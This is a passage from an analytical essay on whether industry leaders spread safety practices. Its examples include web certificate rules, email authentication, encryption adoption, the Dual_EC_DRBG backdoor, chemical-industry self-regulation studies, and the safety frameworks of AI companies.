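| 2012 | 60 months |
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

Certificate authorities may have changed their votes out of resignation, since Apple had shown in 2020 that a no vote would not stop it. They may also have done so because automation had become common and several of them now sold it. The votes alone are not enough to show which explanation is right. DigiCert's later conduct does look like obedience to a rule, since it cut its maximum certificate lifetime to 199 days on 24 February 2026, three weeks early and one day under the limit.

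Let's Encrypt had issued 90-day certificates since it began, five years before Apple's 2020 limit, so the limit did not affect its customers. Though smaller than the browser makers, it showed on a large scale that short lifetimes are practical when software renews the certificates. The browser makers then imposed short lifetimes on authorities that would not have copied the practice. Let's Encrypt now plans to reach 45 days for all ordinary users in February 2028, a year before the rule limits lifetimes to 47 days.

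Nobody has published a count of the attacks that shorter certificate lifetimes have prevented, so Bailey's complaint still has some merit. The benefit is clear in principle, though, because a key stolen on the day of issue was useful for up to 825 days in 2019 and will be useful for at most 47 days from 2029.

### Certificate transparency

Certificate authorities sometimes issue a certificate to the wrong person, and for a long time the real owner of the domain name had no way to find out. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created a false certificate for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed certificate transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, each log returns a signed timestamp, and the browser refuses a certificate without enough timestamps. Site owners can check the logs for certificates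 they didn't request.

*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) explains that Chrome could not immediately require proof of public logging for all certificates without breaking a large part of the web. Chrome started in 2015 with the most expensive class of certificate. It extended the requirement to Symantec's new certificates from June 2016, and to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018 (Google, *Certificate Transparency*). Apple required the same proof for certificates issued after 15 October 2018. Firefox did not enforce the rule on desktop computers until February 2025, with version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

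Firefox's lag of nearly seven years looks more like free riding than indifference. Authorities that had to satisfy Chrome were already logging their certificates, and the logs are public, so Firefox users had much of the benefit. Mozilla had even relied on the logs in 2020, when a participant in the debate over the 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes noted that they made violations easy to detect without any change to Firefox. Unlike the followers in Hoel's model, Mozilla had no ongoing effort to cut back and could simply postpone the engineering work.

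In this case the market leader both created the standard and enforced it. It also needed far fewer people to act than it had with HTTPS. A certificate authority can put the receipts inside the certificate, so a rule aimed at some dozens of authorities changed millions of sites, and most website owners did not have to do anything.

### The bulk-email rules

Anyone can send an email with a false sender address. Three standards deal with this. With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message. With DMARC, the owner publishes what a receiving service should do with a message if neither check confirms the address that the reader sees. Yahoo and Cisco did much of the early work on DKIM, and a group that included PayPal, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced DMARC in 2012. Many senders ignored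 DMARC for more than a decade. They had to set it up themselves, while much of the benefit went to people who might otherwise have received forged mail.

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that from February 2024 bulk senders would have to use the email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google defined a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. It also required an easy way to unsubscribe and a spam complaint rate below 0.3 percent. Google would delay and eventually refuse mail that broke the rules. In April 2025 Microsoft announced similar authentication rules for its consumer mail services, with the same threshold of 5,000, and applied them from 5 May.

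Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent in 2024. The figure comes from the company that made the rule, but it is based on messages that arrived at Gmail's own servers. After a decade of slow progress, it is hard to attribute such a large fall within a year to anything other than the rule. Microsoft's effect is much harder to measure because most large senders to Outlook also send to Gmail, so they had already complied. The payment-card industry's rules also began to require protection against forged email at the end of March 2025, five weeks before Microsoft's deadline.

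The rules share a weakness with the 2016 pledge on automatic braking. A domain's owner can meet Google's, Yahoo's and Microsoft's requirements by publishing a DMARC policy of "none", which means the owner asks receiving services to take no action against forged messages. Many owners did this, so the number of domains with a DMARC policy overstates how many use it to block forgeries. Still, Google and Yahoo set a stricter norm than senders had reached voluntarily, and they could do so because companies that send newsletters need to reach Gmail users.

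### The Signal protocol and WhatsApp

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the company that carries it. Apple built its own version into iMessage in 2011. The version that spread furthest came from Open Whisper Systems, a very small organisation. Its founder, Moxie Marlinspike, designed what became the Signal protocol with Trevor Perrin in 2013. The protocol changes the encryption key with every message, so someone who steals one key can read very little. Its designers published it, and other developers could use it.

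WhatsApp, which belonged to Facebook, began to adopt the Signal protocol in 2014 and finished in April 2016, when it had more than a billion users. Those users did not have to choose the protocol or know that it existed. For years afterwards, Signal's own app had only a small fraction of WhatsApp's users. Without a large distributor, the protocol would have protected mainly people who went looking for protection.

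This jump needs no statistical analysis, because WhatsApp switched its own service over. Rivals' responses are a better test of whether a leader sets norms, and they were slow. Facebook's other messaging app, Messenger, offered the protocol as an option in 2016 but made it the default only from December 2023. Google's Messages app had turned it on for one-to-one chats between its users by mid-2021. Telegram, with hundreds of millions of users, still does not encrypt ordinary chats end to end. Many customers stayed with the slower apps even though they could see the difference, so the penalty for lagging must have been small.

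WhatsApp can now put more pressure on some other messaging services to match its security. Since March 2024, European competition law has required it to let other services connect to it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, expects those services to use the Signal protocol or show that their own is as secure.

WhatsApp's example also did not extend to backups until 2021, when it let users end-to-end encrypt the copies they kept on Google's or Apple's servers.

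### A flawed random-number generator

A popular product can also spread a weakness. Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. Many companies got theirs from BSAFE, a widely used encryption software library from RSA Security. In 2004 RSA made a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG the library's default. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes encryption standards for the US government, approved it in 2006 as one of four generators.

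The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two public points on a curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. At each step the generator outputs most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to produce the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output, that person can recover sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying by d gives

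d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

which reveals the next secret number and everything the generator will produce from then on.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. The points in the standard came from the National Security Agency (NSA), and nobody outside the agency knows whether it kept d. RSA left the default in place for six more years. In September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents from Snowden, it told customers to stop using the generator. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a contract that made the generator the default, and that the agency had used RSA's early adoption to argue for NIST's approval. RSA denied ever intending to weaken its products.

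If Reuters is right, the choice made by RSA, a leading supplier, helped turn a weak practice into an official standard. But most of RSA's competitors did not make the generator their default. It was much slower than the other three in the standard, and cryptographers distrusted it. The weakness mainly affected RSA's own customers, who had trusted the library's settings and could not detect the problem from the generator's output.

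Juniper, a maker of network equipment, had also used the generator, with a different Q. In December 2015 it disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which would have let anyone who knew the matching d read traffic the equipment was supposed to protect.

### Third-party cookies

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie belongs to another company with content on the page, usually an advertising firm, which can recognise the same browser on thousands of sites and record what its user reads. Blocking these cookies protects privacy more than safety, but it shows what happens when smaller firms adopt a strict practice and the market leader has a reason not to.

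Firefox began to block cookies from known trackers by default in September 2019, and Safari blocked all third-party cookies by default from March 2020. In January 2020 Google said that Chrome would phase out third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the date to 2023, then to 2024, then to 2025. In January 2024 it restricted the cookies for 1 percent of users as a test. That July it dropped the plan and proposed to let users choose instead, and in April 2025 it decided not to show users a new prompt for that choice.

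Apple forced the whole industry to adopt shorter certificate lifetimes even though it had a smaller share of users than Chrome, but its cookie rule did not spread. A site has one certificate for all its visitors, so the strictest browser's limit determines how long it can last. Cookies work separately in each browser, so an advertising firm can lose track of Safari's users and still follow Chrome's. Apple's rule therefore did not force Chrome or the advertisers to change. Chrome's users could have switched to a more private browser, but few did.

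Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it had an obvious reason to delay removing third-party cookies. There was also a serious objection to removing them, because Google could still learn about people from its own search engine and YouTube, while rival advertising firms could not. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating in January 2021 because the change might strengthen Google's position, much as a costly rule can help a dominant firm in Salop and Scheffman's model. Google promised in 2022 not to remove the cookies until the regulator was satisfied. The regulator released Google from its promises in October 2025, after Google had dropped the plan to remove the cookies, and Google retired most of the technologies it had built to replace them.

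## Statistical studies of voluntary safety codes

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a chemical company has kept a promise to run its factories more carefully, so researchers compare large samples of firms that signed a safety code with firms that did not. Several of the best-known studies concern Responsible Care, a code that the largest American chemical companies promoted after a disaster in Bhopal, India. The market leaders in this case are the companies with the largest output.

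### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry began Responsible Care soon afterwards, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American version dates from October 1989. The country's main chemical trade association, whose roughly 180 members made most of its chemicals, required every member to sign it.

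The American code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results, unlike the 2016 braking pledge. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress, and no outsider checked the grades. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled any member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other.

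King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for its size and line of business. Only about one firm in ten belonged to Responsible Care, but these members owned about a third of the plants. Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than their size and products would predict.

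Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to comparable plants. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox describe the evidence that members did worse as weak, but none of their tests showed members doing better.

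The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the average member. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, the leaders' code did more to speed up emission reductions at other firms than at their own. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may have affected the two groups differently.

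### What selection into membership hides

Firms choose whether to sign a voluntary code, so members and non-members may have differed before the code existed. Suppose 100 plants do dangerous work and average 4 accidents a year in total, while another 100 do simple work and average 1. Joining a code halves a plant's accident rate, and 80 of the dangerous plants join but only 20 of the simple ones. The 100 members will then average 1.7 accidents a year in total and the 100 non-members 1.6, so members will look slightly less safe even though the code halved their accident rate.

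Selection bias can also make a code look more effective than it is, because the firms that sign may already have been planning to improve. The same problem affects comparisons between AI companies that make voluntary commitments and those that don't.

Economists try to get round this with an instrument, a factor that affects whether a firm joins but does not otherwise affect the result. They can then compare firms that the factor pushed towards joining with firms that it did not. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses the characteristics of a firm's other plants as its instrument. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, which would make its plant in Louisiana a member too. That pressure should not otherwise change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes.

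One study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by members of the code released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year, so membership set plants back by about four years.

The size of that effect is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members polluted about 20 percent more. With instrumental variables, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and could have been due to chance, so much of the raw gap came from the kind of firm that joined. In both versions, Responsible Care did not produce a large reduction in pollution.

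### Fewer accidents

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission recommended that the drilling industry set up a scheme modelled on Responsible Care, although nobody had yet tested whether that code prevented accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched government accident records to 2,963 chemical plants for 1988 to 2001, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

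Firms that had joined the code had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other firms. After correcting for selection into the code, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that it instead prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A firm with a high share had to cut its pollution anyway, so the code's pollution requirements added little cost. The estimate is sound only if that share has no separate connection with accidents. They argue that it doesn't, because companies use different equipment to control these pollutants than to prevent explosions, and different agencies regulate the two. But firms that handle more hazardous chemicals may also run their plants differently.

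The result also has a wide margin of error. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it implies that without the code, members would have had nearly four times the accident rate of other firms. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate, so the evidence that the code reduced accidents is stronger than the evidence for how much.

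Membership could reduce accidents without reducing pollution because companies face different costs and benefits for each. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Managers can often prevent accidents by paying more attention, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting toxic releases usually takes new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them. Responsible Care also required chief executives to sign their companies' reports, and at regional meetings chief executives of leading firms pressed their counterparts at lagging firms. This pressure may be enough to get a manager to hold safety audits but not to rebuild a plant.

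### A reputation that firms share

Responsible Care may have benefited its members without making them cleaner. In the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. After Bhopal, a Dow vice president recalled, companies realised that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

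Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), used share prices to measure the reputation that chemical firms share. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and tracked the shares of 735 other firms with chemical operations over the five days after each one. Before Bhopal, the average accident cut the value of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent. After Responsible Care began, it was negligible.

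An accident at a member firm did less damage to other firms' shares than an accident at a non-member. When another firm had an accident, members' own shares did not fall any less than non-members'. Barnett and King think members' accidents did less damage most likely because members opened their plants to visitors and explained the risks to local officials, so an accident came as less of a shock. They did not measure this communication. They also tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the reduction in damage, and found that the time since the disaster did not.

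Since outsiders gained as much as members, any firm could have left the work to others. But a company as large as Du Pont bears so much of the industry's reputational loss that joining can benefit it even if smaller firms contribute nothing. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, found that firms' behaviour was more consistent with wanting to sustain a scheme that helped the whole industry than with seeking benefits reserved for members. This is good evidence that leading firms will start and sustain a safety code. However, King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, whereas fishermen who share a fishery must catch fewer fish to protect it. Nash notes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or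 considers unsafe.

### Do outside audits help?

King and Lenox blamed the lack of outside checks and penalties. The association was defensive at first, and its spokesman was quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) as saying that it had already replaced the old codes. It then made outside certification compulsory for members from 2005, which let researchers compare the same code with and without audits.

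Two studies found that the audits had no measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members among 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that the reforms seemed to have had a positive effect, but the study he cited on toxic chemicals appeared in 2005, too early to show what compulsory certification achieved.

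Studies of ISO 14001 are more favourable to audits. This international standard, first published in 1996, tells an organisation how to manage its environmental effects and requires an outside auditor to confirm that it does so. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on pollution. In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 American plants, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than others and complied better with government rules, even after corrections for selection. They called ISO 14001 a scheme with a weak sword because outside auditors check the plants but the public does not see their findings.

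The findings on Responsible Care and ISO 14001 are hard to reconcile. The Responsible Care studies have one advantage, because the association imposed audits on all its members at once, including those that would not have asked for them. A plant that seeks ISO 14001 certification may already have decided to improve, and the reliability of any correction for this selection depends on the instrument used. Buyers also treat the two programs differently, since many manufacturers ask their suppliers for an ISO 14001 certificate and a plant that loses it can lose customers.

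### Promises made under a regulator's eye

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied plants that had promised American environmental regulators to look for and report their own violations, usually in return for lower penalties. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors often, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

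*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that self-policing plants had fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals. The evidence was strong for plants with clean records and absent for those with worse ones. Regulators also inspected self-policing plants less, which makes sense for plants with clean records. If regulators did this for every plant that promised to police itself, they would remove the scrutiny that makes plants keep that promise.

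The nuclear industry's code was backed by an unusually strong regulator. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its findings about a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. The institute also had only a few dozen companies to watch, and they hardly competed on price, so careful operators did not lose customers to careless ones.

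Governments can support a voluntary scheme without punishing anyone. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme in which a company with a "clean" certificate can delay inspections and possible fines. They also note that regulators in Japan and Europe can persuade companies to join by raising the prospect of stricter law. Researchers disagree about whether such schemes cut pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found American voluntary programmes quite effective and others, including some by two of the three, that found them ineffective at best.

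These studies provide stronger support for inspections by someone with legal power than for audits alone. They also suggest that the penalty need not be explicit. A plant that expects an inspector has a reason to keep its promises, whereas one that signs to escape a penalty gets what it wanted as soon as it signs.

### The California effect

A strict rule can also spread because companies want to sell in the place that imposes it. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. American law lets California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and since 1977 it has let other states adopt California's limits. Carmakers could not afford to lose such a large market, so they developed cleaner cars for it, which made it cheaper to meet the same limits elsewhere.

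Vogel found a similar process in Europe. German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they exported to the United States, so they had less to lose than French and Italian makers of small cars when Germany pressed for stricter European emission limits in the 1980s. Exporters may even gain from a strict rule at home if it raises their domestic rivals' costs, as in Salop and Scheffman's model.

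The leader in this case is a government, California. It sells no cars, but it can bar those that fail its tests, which makes it a gatekeeper like Apple with its certificate rule. It had used that power in 1964, when it approved outside suppliers' exhaust devices, which pushed Detroit's carmakers to move faster. A gatekeeper has less influence when companies can cheaply make two versions of a product. For years, American carmakers built separate California versions of some models.

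In 2012, Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer tested the argument across countries using car emission standards. They found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict limits tended to have stricter limits. This fits Vogel's account, though a government that wants a modern car industry might pursue exports and cleaner cars together, without one causing the other.

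Trade also seems to spread voluntary standards. In a 2006 study of 108 countries, Prakash and Potoski found that companies adopted the environmental management standard ISO 14001 more often when it was already widely used in their country's main export markets. Trade in general did not have this effect, and exporting to countries where few companies used the standard gave companies no reason to adopt it.

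## Safety frameworks at AI companies: who copied whom

AI companies' safety frameworks, which tie extra safeguards to dangerous capabilities, went from an idea to a legal requirement in about two years, whereas American chemical companies ran Responsible Care for about fifteen years before they had to accept outside audits.

The market leaders in this section are the frontier developers. When the first frameworks appeared, OpenAI was well ahead of the others in users and technology.

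### From one framework to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 and credited METR with the idea. METR published its own general proposal a week later.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came three months after Anthropic's policy. OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. A high rating for cyberattacks, for example, meant that a model could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and would stop developing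 one whose risk was still critical.

OpenAI thanked the organisations that had published Responsible Scaling Policies, but linked to METR's proposal rather than Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written for regulators, also credits METR with introducing the idea.

Anthropic's framework probably influenced OpenAI's, since OpenAI adopted the same basic structure so soon afterwards. But governments were already pressing for something similar. OpenAI said its framework was partly meant to meet the voluntary commitments it and six other companies made at the White House in July 2023. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. If OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, the market leader was following a smaller rival, which does not fit the strong claim that only market leaders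 can set safety norms.

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promise followed the pattern of the existing frameworks. Companies would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and hold back a model if they could not.

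Of the nine companies that published their first framework after Seoul, six did so in February 2025. Meta's appeared a week before the Paris summit and 17 months after Anthropic's. This jump at the deadline resembles the one Apple's certificate rule produced, and is good evidence that the Seoul promise determined when these companies acted. However, Anthropic and METR had influenced what the promise contained.

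*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had signed the promise but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the promise nor published a framework.

### How much the followers copied

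Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Vague wording such as "may consider" earned less than a firm promise. Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance each counted for a quarter of the total.

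| Company | First framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% |
| Magic | 2024 | 11% |
| Naver | 2024 | 10% |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% |
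| Nvidia | Early 2025 | 16% |

The median is 18 percent. The three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul promise average 29 percent, and the nine that published later average 16 percent. One likely reason is that the early companies wanted a framework, while many of the later ones mainly needed to publish something by the deadline.

The followers copied the basic procedure most faithfully. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and most watch for two to four of the same kinds of danger. They copied much less of the measures for enforcing it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and release decisions and oversees compliance, and no other company scored above 25 percent for a similar post. Even the two leaders did not adopt each other's best ideas. OpenAI scored 90 percent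 for a standing group that advises its leadership on safety, while Anthropic, which has no such group, scored 10 percent.

This fits the prediction that followers match what outsiders can easily see, since few journalists or recruits will read a framework closely enough to notice that nobody outside management can stop a release.

A company that combined the best commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues define the leading group as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, but the other seven companies have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, promises yearly external audits and has a management committee for AI risk. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives its board the final decision on risky models. Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders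 could learn from these companies, but also that a company without a frontier model can commit to a lot because it may never have to keep its promises.

The scores measure what companies wrote, and they have several limits.

- A company with strong private practices and a short document scores badly, and one that breaks detailed promises scores well.
- The criteria reward having a process, whether or not it is any good. A company can earn marks for setting a threshold that is far too high.
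- The scoring involves judgement. Several researchers reviewed each score, but AI Lab Watch, a separate project with broader criteria, puts Meta far below Google DeepMind.
- SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.
- Low totals are partly a result of the benchmark, which comes from industries with decades of practice.

The study also did not measure copying directly, and two similar frameworks may both have drawn on METR's proposal or the Seoul text.

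### Did companies keep their promises?

In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored sixteen companies on how well their public conduct met the eight earlier White House commitments they had signed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little above half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders had no evidence of protection. The commitments did not require companies to publish such evidence, so a company could guard its weights well and still score zero.

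There is some evidence that the leaders acted on their own frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk to an agent in ChatGPT, also without proof that the agent had reached that level of risk. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's lead, but it is at least as likely that the companies' models reached similar abilities at about the same time and that each company's own policy required it to act.

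Other companies fell short of their safety commitments or changed them. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to publishing its test results. The model's cyber capabilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's February draft framework. The final version, published in August, dropped those thresholds, replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, and removed a promise to have outsiders test the company's safeguards.

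The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from September 2025, was vaguer than the second in several places. The second defined one danger level partly as doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI progress, while the third referred only to a substantial acceleration. The second also named the internal councils responsible for decisions, where the third mentioned an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify a public document while improving what it does internally. But neither company explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether either had learned something or lowered its standards.

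### Clauses about less careful rivals

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful. The reasoning is that once another company has released a dangerous model without safeguards, one more company's caution may not protect anyone.

Anthropic's version of this clause grew broader, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it covered any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate.

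In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it adjust its own safeguards if a rival has released or developed a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These terms are more restrictive than Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

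By September 2025, Google DeepMind could consider competitors' models when deciding whether a risk was acceptable. Meta's highest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so the threshold can stop applying once another company has a similar model.

A made-up example shows the weakness of these clauses. Suppose one company releases a model without safeguards, and criminals use it to carry out 10 serious attacks a year. Four careful companies have models that would each add 2 attacks a year without safeguards. Each of the four can truthfully say that 2 is small next to 10, but if all four drop their safeguards, the total rises from 10 to 18. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay stronger than the careless rival's does not prevent this, because the other companies only have to beat the least careful one.

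Stelling and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They also report the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. In the model of racing teams, that disadvantage also makes a leader cut back on safety when a rival gets close. The clauses can't remove the pressure, but conditions like OpenAI's at least require a company to say publicly that it is giving in to it.

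### Anthropic's third version

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Earlier versions had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, and the new version drops it.

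Anthropic also divided its safeguards into two groups. It will keep some whatever its rivals do, including the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now presents others as recommendations for the whole industry. These include Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND that should protect model weights from theft by a hostile state. Google DeepMind had described its own security levels as recommendations for the industry a year earlier.

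According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards, which the company could lower if others did not match them. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will add stronger ones if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards and the others did not, it would fall behind, less responsible companies might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

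Anthropic had set an example for more than two years, and eleven other companies had published frameworks, yet it did not believe that they would match its most expensive safeguards. This is important evidence about the race to the top because Anthropic is the company that most wants the theory to be true. Its example had spread the practice of publishing a framework much further than the sacrifices that a framework was supposed to require.

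Under new commitments in Version 3.0, Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. It will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, nonbinding goals. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. This last promise commits Anthropic to following competitors that do better. It could matter a good deal, but competitors keep many of their safeguards secret, and the "similar cost" condition excludes the cases where matching is hardest.

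Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They think admitting a constraint is better than retaining a promise the company would probably break, and that the old escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate the extra risk from its models. They also praise the reporting on internal models and the promise to match rivals, and stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

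But Williams and Freund worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a convincing signal of danger, much like the leader's costly effort in Hermalin's model. A report that calls the risk too high while the company carries on would not have the same effect. Anthropic also still assesses itself in most cases. If it believes that only collective action can solve the problem, they argue, it should campaign harder for regulation. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and these companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without adopting the new reports.

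### What other companies did next

Anthropic has since strengthened its reporting rules. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. But the thresholds have changed again too, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated ones for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

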